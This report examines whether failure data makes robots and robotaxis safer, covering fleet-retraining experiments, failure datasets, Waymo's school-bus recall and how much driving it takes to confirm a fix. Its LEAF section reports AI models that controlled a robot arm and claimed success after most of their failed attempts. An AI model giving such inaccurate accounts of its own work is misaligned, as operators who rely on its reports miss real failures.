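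The improvement came with a serious drawback, because the model missed half of the unsafe actions when it used the reports. The researchers noticed that the model tended to treat the lack of a similar crash in the library as a sign that an action was safe. Their library had only about 1,400 reports, so many dangerous situations had no match. A second version, which also considers alternative actions and looks up cases for each, recognized just as many reasonable actions. It reduced the share of unsafe actions labeled reasonable from 36 to 24 percent, which is still far too high for a system that decides what a car may do.

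The system judged still images and short descriptions and never drove a car, even in simulation. Patrikar and colleagues say it may be too slow to use while driving, and suggest using it to check policies offline. They also list judging distances and blocked views as a weakness of the models they used. Newer models would probably be faster and better at this.

A company that looks up reports instead of retraining could add a rival's crash to the library on the day the report became public, without the risk of making its policy worse at other tasks, such as merging. But the system can't match a crash on a detail that the narrative left out, such as a parked van.

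## Whether failure data makes robots that handle objects more reliable

Robot arms fail far more often than cars crash, and their failures usually do little harm. A robot learning to pack phones can drop the lid twenty times in an afternoon, and each time someone picks up the lid and starts the next attempt. Researchers can therefore retrain real robots on real failures and measure the results, which was rarely possible in the driving experiments.

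### Why robot datasets left failures out

Most robot policies, like many driving policies, learn by imitation, so training them on a recording of a robot knocking over a vase would teach them to do the same. The simplest way to prevent this is to delete the recording.

Teams also favored successes because robot time is expensive. Ye and colleagues point out that every hour on a real robot needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. A team with a limited budget would rather spend those hours on clean demonstrations. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) add in *Guardian* that letting a policy run until it fails is slow and unsafe. Staging failures by hand is laborious and produces little variety.

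Pacaud and colleagues got around this by creating failures from successes. In a simulator, they altered the robot's actions so that, for example, the gripper closed beside the object. They couldn't alter the actions in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instructions. A video of a robot putting a spoon in a bowl becomes an example of failure if the instruction says to put the spoon next to the bowl. They used the resulting examples, more than 36,000 in total and about half of them failures, to train a model that judges whether a robot has completed a step. On three sets of real recordings, the model judged between 77 and 86 percent of the steps correctly. However, the relabeled videos don't show objects slipping or breaking, because the robots had carried out their original instructions successfully.

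In November 2026, Ye and colleagues still listed the collection of failure and recovery data among the field's six open challenges.

### What a dropped cup can teach

Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup by the rim and the cup slips. Engineers can penalize the slip in training, which makes the robot less likely to grip the rim again. They can also treat the slip as a sign that the robot needs more practice grasping cups, and train it on more recordings of good grasps. Or a person can take the controls as the cup starts to slip and show the robot how to save it.

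Penalizing a failed action trains the policy to avoid it, but not what to do instead. Extra training on the step that failed works only if someone has recordings of robots getting that step right. A human correction supplies the missing action, but each one takes an operator's time, and a fleet of 100 robots can fail much faster than a few operators can step in.

### How 96 robots learned to pack phones

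In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the largest of these experiments, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks and used failures to choose what the robots practiced. The team came from Tsinghua University, the computing company Infinigence AI and AgiBot, which makes the robots. In the longest task, which takes two to three minutes, a robot puts a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closes the lid.

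The robots started with a policy that had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people watched for safety, reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure, but nobody showed the robots a better move. The software then worked like this:

1. If an attempt succeeded, its recording went into a library that all the robots shared.
2. If it failed, the software cut out up to three seconds of the recording, stopping a third of a second before the end. The last frames may show only the aftermath, such as a lid already lying on the table.
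3. The software searched the successful recordings for moments when the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints were most similar to those in the clip. A successful robot could have taken up to twice as long over the same movement.
4. It kept the ten best matches and added a second of recording before and after each.
5. Training then used those stretches more often, and the policy imitated what the successful robots had done in them.

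The policy was never trained to imitate the failed actions. In one failed attempt, for example, the left arm kept adjusting the lid's angle until the lid toppled over. The software then found recordings of other attempts that had got the lid on, and the policy trained on those.

Each one-second piece of a successful recording has a priority, which the software updates after every failure:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the piece that lies inside a matching stretch

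A new piece of training data starts with a priority of 0.5. If it falls entirely within the matches for three failures in a row, its priority rises to about 3.0, while the priority of a piece that matches none of them drops to 0.34. Training then samples the matching piece about nine times as often as the other.

The phone-packing run lasted from 10:37 in the morning to 6:30 in the evening, with an hour for lunch, and the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. Yu and colleagues then tested the policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. The original policy had packed 95 phones out of 120, or 79.2 percent. The retrained policy packed 118, or 98.3 percent. They tested the other tasks in the same way:

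| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The last column comes from six people who operated the robots by remote control. It is a weak benchmark because their skill varied so much. One packed 5 phones out of 20, while two others each packed 19.

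Phone packing was tested in only 120 trials, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 percent. Even at the measured 1.7 percent, a factory that packs 1,000 phones a day would have about 17 failures daily.

### Whether the failures did the work

Yu and colleagues used 16 robots to test whether the failures helped or the robots would have improved just from practicing their own successes. When failures guided the practice, the policy packed 86.7 percent of the phones. When the policy practiced all the successes equally, it packed 64.2 percent, less than before the extra training. This is strong evidence that the failures mattered, and few of the driving experiments had such a clean control.

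However, the method is sensitive to its settings. Four of the six altered versions the researchers tried, which included the one without failures, fell below the original 79.2 percent. Changing the 0.88 in the formula to 0.8 lowered the result to 70.8 percent. A company that copied the method would have to find settings that worked for its own robots, and could easily make its policy worse while searching for them.

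Small fleets also did badly. On all five tasks, the policy from the smallest fleet succeeded less often than the policy it started from, although for flowers and T-shirts the difference was small enough to be chance. For phone packing the results rose steadily with the number of robots:

| Robots in training | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
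| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to match their failures. A company with four robots would have been better off not retraining, which supports the argument that small operators should pool their data. But every robot ran for the same amount of time, so the larger fleets also had more data, and four robots that ran for several weeks might have done as well as 96 that ran for a day.

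The experiment also tested learning within one fleet, not sharing between companies. All the robots were the same model and worked at one site, so it remains open whether the gains would carry over to a different robot body. The method uses a failure recording only to search for recordings of the same step done correctly, so a company that received one would already need such recordings of its own robots. Its robots' cameras and joints would also have to be similar enough for the software to find a match. Each attempt to pack a phone produces about 1.6 gigabytes of recordings, so a written report could not replace them.

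### Learning from the failed actions themselves

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes more direct use of failed attempts. A separate model learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing at any moment in a recording. Actions that bring the robot closer to success than expected get a positive label, and the others get a negative one. The policy, which is the model that controls the robot, trains on all the actions with their labels. When it runs on a robot, engineers give it the positive label, so it can learn from bad actions without copying them.

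Yu and colleagues built their own version of RECAP for comparison. It averaged 85.8 percent across the five tasks, compared with 97.3 percent for their method. The RECAP version improved charger plugging from 60.0 to 82.5 percent, but phone packing fell slightly, to 75.0 percent.

The two methods were compared on unequal terms. The original RECAP goes through several rounds of collecting data and retraining, but the version tested went through only one. For phone packing, that version trained on 458 new attempts and 978 older ones, while the 96 robots had made almost 10,000 new attempts. RECAP did use human corrections, though, which the other method did not. The results show that failure data can improve a policy without new corrections, but they don't show which method would perform better with equal amounts of data.

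### 85,969 failures in simulation

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, tested all three uses of failure. They ran an existing policy on 85 tasks in two simulators and kept all 124,354 attempts, of which 85,969 failed. In one simulator, the policy succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

They sorted what went wrong into 36 types:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not following the instruction | 5 | The robot picks up the wrong object |
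| Handling | 14 | The robot grips an object and then loses it |
| Order and coordination | 10 | One arm lets go before the other has a hold |
| Breaking a rule of the task | 7 | The robot touches something the task forbids it to touch |

A separate list of 15 outcomes records which goal the robot missed, such as an object ending up in the wrong position. Three more labels record whether the robot recovered, tried and failed to recover, or still hadn't fixed the problem at the last check. This labeling is close to what Ye and colleagues want from failure records, and it separates causes that would be lumped together under a single "task failed" label.

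Google's Gemini model wrote the detailed labels for 29,500 of the attempts, and people checked some of those labels. Gemini's labels agreed with human reference labels 82 percent of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. Some of the labels are therefore wrong, and training on them will sometimes incorrectly penalize a policy.

To use failures as penalties, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to watch the robot and calculate a reward:

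reward = progress on the task + success at the end − penalties for failures

They then trained policies for five simulated tasks. With the simulator's own reward, which only registers success or failure at the end, the policies succeeded 40.8 percent of the time on average. The new reward raised the average by 9.8 points, to 50.6 percent. Policies trained with a learned reward for progress and success, but without the penalties, averaged only 40.0 percent, so knowledge of the failures seems to explain the gain. Most of the gain came from two tasks, pressing a stapler and adjusting a bottle. The average gain on the other three was about 3 points.

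The practice test worked somewhat like the one with the 96 robots. The researchers identified the kinds of action that the policy often got wrong and retrained it on expert demonstrations of those actions. Its success rate was then 46.2 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for a policy trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Guided practice helped on four of the tasks but lowered success by 7 points on the bottle task, where penalties had helped most.

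The team tested corrections on real robot arms that stacked blocks or put a block in a basket. When the policy missed a grasp or dropped a block, an operator took over and finished the task. A policy trained on these corrections succeeded in about 86 percent of trials, compared with 79 percent for one trained on the same amount of extra ordinary demonstrations. Each policy had only 100 trials, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

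The corrections came from the real arms' own failures, so none of these tests shows that the 85,969 simulated failures can improve a real robot. Simulators are a convenient source of failures because they automatically record contacts, positions and whether the task succeeded. But whether a cup slips in simulation depends on the simulator's model of friction, and the gap between simulation and reality may be widest when a grip fails.

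### Generated failures and open recordings

A team with only a few real failures can use them to generate synthetic ones. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) describes an NVIDIA method that combines the robot's motion from a recorded failure with the scene from a successful recording. A video model then generates what would happen. For example, if a robot dropped a reel of electronic parts outside a bin, the model can show a similar drop with a different reel and table layout.

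The transferred motion doesn't always cause the same failure, so software and human reviewers labeled each video by what happened in it. They threw out about a tenth as unusable. The team obtained 75 usable failure clips from 23 recorded failures for one industrial task.

Santhosh and colleagues used the clips to train a model that watches for failures. It detected 33 of 36 failures in new real recordings, compared with 28 for the best model trained on real data alone. It also raised no false alarms in 41 clean recordings, while the other model raised them in 5. The researchers corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, which may have made the results slightly better than they would be in a factory. They didn't retrain the policy that controls the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would drop fewer objects.

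*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, in which general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm. In one task, a thin card lies flat on a board, so the gripper can't pick it up from above and has to slide it to the edge first. The team released data from 3,303 attempts for anyone to use, including 2,260 failures, with camera images, movements and the models' written reasoning. Makers of commercial robots have no general duty to report even a one-line description of such failures.

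Xie and colleagues have so far trained their four policies only on the successes in this collection. The best policy solved 16.1 percent of new test cases on the first attempt. The team leaves training on the failures to future work, so nobody yet knows how useful these open failure recordings are as training data.

Their tests do show how much the content of a failure record matters. They gave fresh copies of the AI models different amounts of information about an earlier failed attempt. Telling the models the hidden cause raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 43 to 93 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 29 to 71 percent. Models told only that the attempt had failed tended to repeat the same mistake, or to adjust the speed or force when the whole approach was wrong. An engineer has a similar problem when a crash narrative leaves out the parked van.

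The models could also learn from a failure without retraining. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 percent of the tasks within three attempts when it had a memory of earlier attempts, and 62 percent when each attempt started fresh. But each attempt involved the same trap, so the memory may not help with a different task.

Robots that judge their own work may not produce accurate failure records. On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, the models reported success after 85 percent of their failed attempts. Opus 5.5 once left two cubes on top of a box's transparent lid and reported that they were inside. It had detected that the gripper kept stopping too early, but interpreted this as the gripper reaching the bottom of the box. A company that relied on such reports would have missed most of these failures. In the 96-robot experiment, people marked every attempt.

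### Finishing the task safely

All these experiments count finished tasks or correctly recognized failures. None of their scores measures force, the risk of injury or damage to objects.

A policy can improve at its task while becoming more dangerous. Suppose a robot fails to pack 208 phones out of 1,000. Almost always, it fails because it stops with the lid in its gripper, but twice it swings the lid toward a worker. After retraining, it fails only 17 times in 1,000, but in 5 of those failures it swings the lid toward a worker. Its success rate has risen from 79 to 98 percent, but the number of dangerous movements has more than doubled.

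Some of the scoring rules relate to damage. Yu and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if the robot moved the vase by more than 2 centimeters, or if it poked the table while assembling the stool. But a robot also failed if it made no progress for more than 8 seconds while arranging flowers, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure. It also doesn't show whether the robots that succeeded pressed too hard on the phone.

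If a robot bangs the phone against the box but still closes the lid, its recording can go into the library as a success for other robots to imitate. The priority formula also favors common failures over serious ones. The extra priority from one failure shrinks by 12 percent with each later failure, so only about 8 percent is left after 20 more. If robots often drop manuals but only once crush a battery, the policy will mostly be trained on handling manuals.

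RoboFailAtlas comes closest to measuring safety. Its failure types include forbidden collisions, entering a prohibited area, disturbing a protected object and exceeding a physical limit, which could be a limit on force. But Zhao and colleagues judged the retrained policies only by whether they finished the task. Finishing a task earned about 2 points, while the first failure of any one type subtracted at most 0.025 and repeats subtracted nothing. A policy could hit a forbidden object, finish the job and still get almost the full reward, losing no more for the collision than for a missed grasp. Engineers could penalize dangerous failures much more heavily, but the policy might then learn to do very little, as some of the driving policies did.

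The tasks also involved no people, so a robot can't learn from these recordings how to avoid injuring a worker. Santhosh and colleagues' detector could be useful near people if it stopped the arm when something started to fall, but they tested it only on recordings.

A more reliable robot may also be safer, because if it drops fewer things, workers have to reach into its workspace less often to clear up. A company could test this by comparing the force of each contact, the number of damaged items and the number of times a person had to step in, before and after retraining. Many robot arms can already estimate contact forces from their motors, so they would need no new hardware for that measurement.

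## Whether fixes hold up on public roads

After retraining its phone-packing robots, a research team could set out the same box 120 times and count the failures. A robotaxi company can't repeat an encounter with a school bus and crossing children 120 times on public streets whenever it changes its software. It installs the update, returns the cars to service and collects evidence over months, during which it may also add cars, expand its service area and release more software.

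### A stopped school bus in Atlanta

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing near the students, and continued down the other side.

There was no crash, so the federal crash-reporting order didn't apply. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation on October 17 with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

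The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and police mail a citation to the owner of any car that illegally passes one. On November 20, the district told Waymo in a letter that the company's cars had committed 19 violations since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

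Waymo explained the failure in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the path. The features had not caused this problem before the update. Engineers have to look for this kind of side effect after any retraining.

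Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17, so every affected car had it within eight weeks of the first known case. Tesla took more than twice as long to update its cars after Joshua Brown's death in 2016.

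On November 24 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether it had a fix and planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December and said its software updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but didn't change them, because they already had the new software. Waymo listed 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

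This should have been an easy case for fleet learning. Waymo had its own logs, knew the cause, and owned every affected car.

### What happened after the update

Waymo had assured the school district on November 5 that software updates were in place. That was the first day of the rollout, so some of the five violations the district counted over the next two weeks may have involved cars with the old software. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total.

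In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. They spent four hours there, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told FOX 7 that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions." Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said there were two or three more violations afterward. The next violations came within days or weeks, and engineers need time to turn recordings into a tested release, so the violations don't show that the data was useless.

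The interest in light patterns suggests that Waymo was also working on how its cars recognize a bus's signals. The recall describes a different mistake, in which the car yielded to the bus but then began to move.

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later incidents, which had yet another immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

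An update that makes the car disregard whether it is blocking a bus can't prevent a person from giving it a wrong answer. As with the Coco robot in Chicago, engineers who saw only that the machine had done the wrong thing might retrain the wrong part of the system. They might instead need to show that person a clearer video, reword the question or have the car wait for a second opinion. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and a single incident can't explain the others.

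While the cause was uncertain, Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026). Hafezizadeh said Waymo "disagreed" with Austin's demand. Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when its cars had trouble around construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, then began updating the cars on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026). Such a restriction protects people even if the first fix is incomplete. The one Austin requested would have taken Waymo's cars out of service for about eight hours every school day.

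On March 25 another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### Most incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026), nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

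NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo said it finished the update. The agency kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March."

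The fix may have reduced the incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Cars with the faulty release were on the road in large numbers for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. Nearly a year passed between then and the query, including perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there were three incidents a week before the fix and one each school week after it, there would be 27 before and 35 after. The fix would have cut the weekly rate by two-thirds, but 56 percent of the incidents would still have happened after it.

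The fleet also changed. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that 2,000 cars had the fifth-generation system, while Waymo counted 3,067 two months later. More cars driving in more places meet more school buses, so violations can rise even if the software improves. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters would give a rate that accounts for the size of the fleet.

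The 19 violations in Austin mentioned in news reports about the query include some from before the fix. The district had already reported 19 in its letter of November 20, 2025, and at least 14 of those happened before November 5.

The district's numbers allow a rough check. It counted 19 violations by November 20 and 24 by mid-January, or five more in about eight weeks. Thanksgiving and the winter vacation probably took up three of those weeks, leaving five weeks of school, in which the old rate of 1.5 a week would have meant seven or eight violations. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be about a 24 percent chance of five or fewer, so these numbers can't show that it helped.

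The violations in those five weeks are enough to rule out a nearly complete fix, though. If the update had cut violations in Austin by 90 percent, there would have been about one in that time, and the chance of five or more would be well under 1 percent. This assumes that Waymo's cars met about as many buses as before. Waymo's service in Austin was expanding, but encounters with buses would have had to grow several times over to explain the difference.

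Waymo's claim about citations suggests the opposite. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the query. At 1.5 citations a week, Waymo would have received about 30 in Austin alone, so receiving none could hardly be luck. If the claim is complete, something greatly reduced the number of citations, and that drop may be the best evidence in this case that a fix worked. But outsiders can't tell which fix was responsible. It might have been a later release, the parking-lot data or better instructions for remote assistants.

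Violations can also go uncited, because a citation requires a bus with a camera, someone to review the video and a police officer who agrees that there was a violation. The autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are the "tip of an iceberg," because many places have no school bus cameras. NHTSA's count may include incidents from Waymo's own monitoring that never led to a citation, so the agency and the company could both be right.

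The query is an investigation and may not lead to a new recall. But the case already shows that a failure known to the company, the regulator and the public continued after the update meant to end it.

### Whether human drivers learn faster

Waymo said its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Austin's police have issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, including 24 to Waymo, or about 1 in 300. If the counts cover the same period, Waymo did better than human drivers only if its cars made up more than 1 in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Its share may well be higher than that in central Austin and is probably lower in the outer suburbs.

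Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo's repeat citations with those of human drivers. About 98 percent of the people who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive another, while Waymo kept getting them. People could have this record without learning from their mistake, because each person meets few stopped buses. Suppose a driver illegally passes 1 in 100 stopped buses and meets two more that semester. Even if the driver has learned nothing, there is a 98 percent chance of no second citation.

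The same Waymo software drives every car in the fleet, so it has many more chances than a single human driver to repeat a mistake if a fix is incomplete. But a fix that works corrects the whole fleet, and no company can correct 7,000 human drivers in 12 days.

### How much driving a test needs

Crashes are harder to study than violations because there are fewer of them. Suppose a company's cars have *a* crashes per million miles before an update and *b* after it. The number of miles needed to detect the change is roughly:

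million miles in each period = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

The formula assumes that crashes happen independently, so the count in any period has a variance equal to its average. If each period covers *m* million miles, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √((a + b) ÷ m).

Researchers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there was none, and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Meeting both conditions requires a real difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and squaring 2.8 gives the 7.84.

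For a fall from 2 crashes per million miles to 1, the company needs about 23.5 million miles before the update and the same again after it:

| Crashes per million miles | Miles in each period | Time for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week | Time for a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 23.5 million | 12 weeks | 5 years |
| From 2 to 1.5 | 110 million | 1 year | 22 years |
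| From 0.2 to 0.1 | 235 million | 2 years and 3 months | 47 years |
| From 0.02 to 0.01 | 2.35 billion | 23 years | 470 years |

The third column uses Waymo's pace in October 2025. Even at that pace, only the first test would finish quickly, and Waymo would have to keep everything else about its cars the same for 24 weeks. Each test needs more miles as a system gets safer, because there are fewer crashes to count. A small operator can't test a fix this way unless its cars crash very often, so it has to rely on simulators and test tracks, despite their problems.

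Counting something more common than crashes makes the test much shorter. The same formula applies to violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus. If cars pass 2 buses in every 1,000 before a fix and 1 in 1,000 after it, the company needs 23,500 encounters in each period to detect the drop.

The Austin school district would need about 31 weeks of school each before and after the update, most of a school year each time, to detect a halving from 1.5 violations a week. It had about 13 weeks before the update. A fall of 90 percent would show up in about seven weeks. So a school district can find out fairly soon that a fix has nearly eliminated a problem, but it may never find out whether a modest fix helped.

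### Avride's update

NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride's robotaxis in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, many of them in Dallas and some in Austin. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one crash caused a minor injury. NHTSA said the cars' driving might be too assertive and not competent enough, according to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents.

On August 20 Avride filed a recall for 223 vehicles. Cars running its older software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding to other vehicles or keeping a safe distance. Avride was to update every affected car by August 31. A public investigation led to a software change in under four months, which is a point in favor of reporting.

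The recall describes only the lane-change problem, one of three that NHTSA's investigators had found. The new software may also respond better to stopped vehicles and objects in the lane, but anyone judging the recall should count lane-change crashes separately. If only those crashes fall, the update probably caused the improvement. If every kind of crash falls equally, the cause may be something else, such as easier routes or more attentive safety monitors.

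A simple comparison of the months before and after August could also mislead. Avride said in response to the investigation that its incidents had been steadily declining relative to its mileage. If that was true and the decline continued, the later months would look better even if the update had done nothing.

It is also too early to judge. At 50,000 miles per car, the 223 cars would drive about 11 million miles a year. To detect a fall from 4 crashes per million miles to 2, Avride would need about 12 million miles of driving before the update and the same after it, or a little over a year for each. By early December, the cars would have driven about 3 million miles with the new software.

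### Why crash rates can't settle the question

Robotaxi companies usually defend their safety records by comparing them with those of human drivers. Waymo told FOX 7 in January 2026 that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. It reports a similar advantage for serious-injury crashes. If these figures are right, a city that replaced human driving with Waymo's would have far fewer injured pedestrians, even with the school-bus problem.

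But Waymo's cars would probably have an advantage even if the company had never retrained them on a failure. They have no human driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, they keep to the speed limit, and their sensors cover every direction at once. Waymo also chooses where they drive. The comparison doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of whatever the company has learned from its own crashes or anyone else's.

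Comparing Waymo with its own past isn't much more reliable. The November release that fixed the recalled defect also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a perfect before-and-after count couldn't separate the fix's effect from theirs.

Crash rates also miss failures that haven't hurt anyone yet. None of the violations that Waymo linked to the recall involved a collision, so none of them raised its crash rate. NHTSA told FOX 7 that vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 through 2023. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one death per 800 billion miles. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year at the human rate would kill a child this way about once in 8,000 years. If it were 100 times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses, the first death might still be 80 years away. Investigators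 therefore have to count violations, rather than wait for deaths, to find the defect.

A company could isolate the effect of failure data by randomly assigning the retrained software and a control version to cars, then running both on the same streets in the same weeks. Waymo's staged rollout resembled this for 12 days, when some cars had the new software and others didn't. At 1.5 violations a week, only two or three incidents would have occurred in Austin in that time. A useful experiment would have taken months, and few people would approve of it, because half the fleet would still have been likely to drive past children getting off a bus.

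Engineers can instead test both versions in closed-loop simulation, using recordings of the same encounters, before releasing either. This avoids the ethical problem but brings back the sim-to-real gap. Waymo validated its November update before releasing it, but the violations continued.

### Whether a rival changed anything

Other companies can read Waymo's recall filing, which describes the mechanism in a few sentences. Their engineers could use it to write a test in which a car has stopped for a school bus and its software predicts that the bus is about to move. NTSB's account of the January incident could be the basis for a second test, in which the remote assistant gives the wrong answer. Neither document reveals much about Waymo's sensors or code.

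Proving that a rival ran these tests and changed its software would be difficult. If its cars had never passed a school bus illegally, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rival had quietly fixed the problem or never had it. The best evidence would be the rival's own dated engineering record or recall filing that gives Waymo's report as the reason for the change. The next best evidence would be a drop in the rival's violations soon after Waymo's filing. Austin's bus cameras could help detect such a drop, since they record every company's cars.

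## What carries over between companies, machines and sectors

A rival that reads Waymo's recall filing can check whether its own cars make the same mistake around school buses. Waymo's recordings or retrained software might also help, depending on how similar the two companies' cars are. They are less likely to help a warehouse robot, which has less in common with either company's cars.

Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist who was hidden by a parked van. The further the lesson has to travel, the more changes along the way:

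| Machine that could learn from the crash | Sensors | Movement | Task | Surroundings and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car of the same model | The same | The same | The same | Perhaps a different city |
| Another company's robotaxi | Different cameras and lasers in different places | Different weight and brakes | The same | Similar streets and cyclists |
| A sidewalk delivery robot | Cameras at knee height | Slow, and able to stop almost at once | Still getting from place to place | Pedestrians on all sides |
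| A warehouse robot arm | Cameras above a table | Joints and a gripper instead of wheels | Picking up goods | Trained workers within reach |

### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a model can do when it moves to a new setting. Their result covers models that answer yes-or-no questions. Without the allowance it makes for measuring from limited samples, it is:

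error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ d + λ

For example, a company may want to give a warehouse robot a model that was trained on a car. The model judges from a camera image whether a person is about to step into the machine's path. Its error in the old setting is the share of street images it gets wrong, say 2 percent.

The term ½ d measures how far warehouses differ from streets. Any two models of the same type will disagree on some share of street images and some share of warehouse images, and ½ d is the largest gap between those two shares across all possible pairs of models. For example, two models might disagree only on people in reflective vests, whom one of them mistakes for traffic cones. If vests appear in 1 percent of street images and 16 percent of warehouse images, the gap for that pair is 15 percentage points, and ½ d is also 15 points if no other pair has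 a larger gap.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error a single model can achieve across both settings, say 1 percent on streets plus 3 percent in warehouses. The limit is then 2 + 15 + 4 = 21 percent, though the real error could be much lower.

A large λ means that the two settings need different answers. Suppose people standing beside a car's path with their backs to it stay where they are, while workers standing the same way beside a robot's path are about to step back from a shelf. If the model can't distinguish the two situations, either answer will be wrong in one setting. If 30 percent of the images in each setting are like this, λ is at least 30 percent. Training on more street data would only strengthen a prediction that is wrong in the warehouse.

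The company could give the model an input that identifies the machine it is running on, so that its output can differ between machines. But then two models could agree on every street image and disagree on every warehouse image, which raises ½ d to 100 percent. The formula then guarantees nothing, so the company needs data from warehouses.

Most companies would mix borrowed data with their own. If a company gives its own data a weight of *w* in training and the borrowed data a weight of 1 − *w*, the error on the mixture differs from the error in the new setting by at most:

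(1 − *w*) × (½ d + λ)

With the numbers above and a weight of 0.8, that is 0.2 × 19, or 3.8 points. A high weight limits the harm from mismatched data, but a company with only a few examples of its own would then learn mostly from those few. The best weight depends on how much of each kind of data there is and how much the two kinds differ. This supports the argument that small companies gain most from pooling, as long as the other companies' machines are similar enough to theirs.

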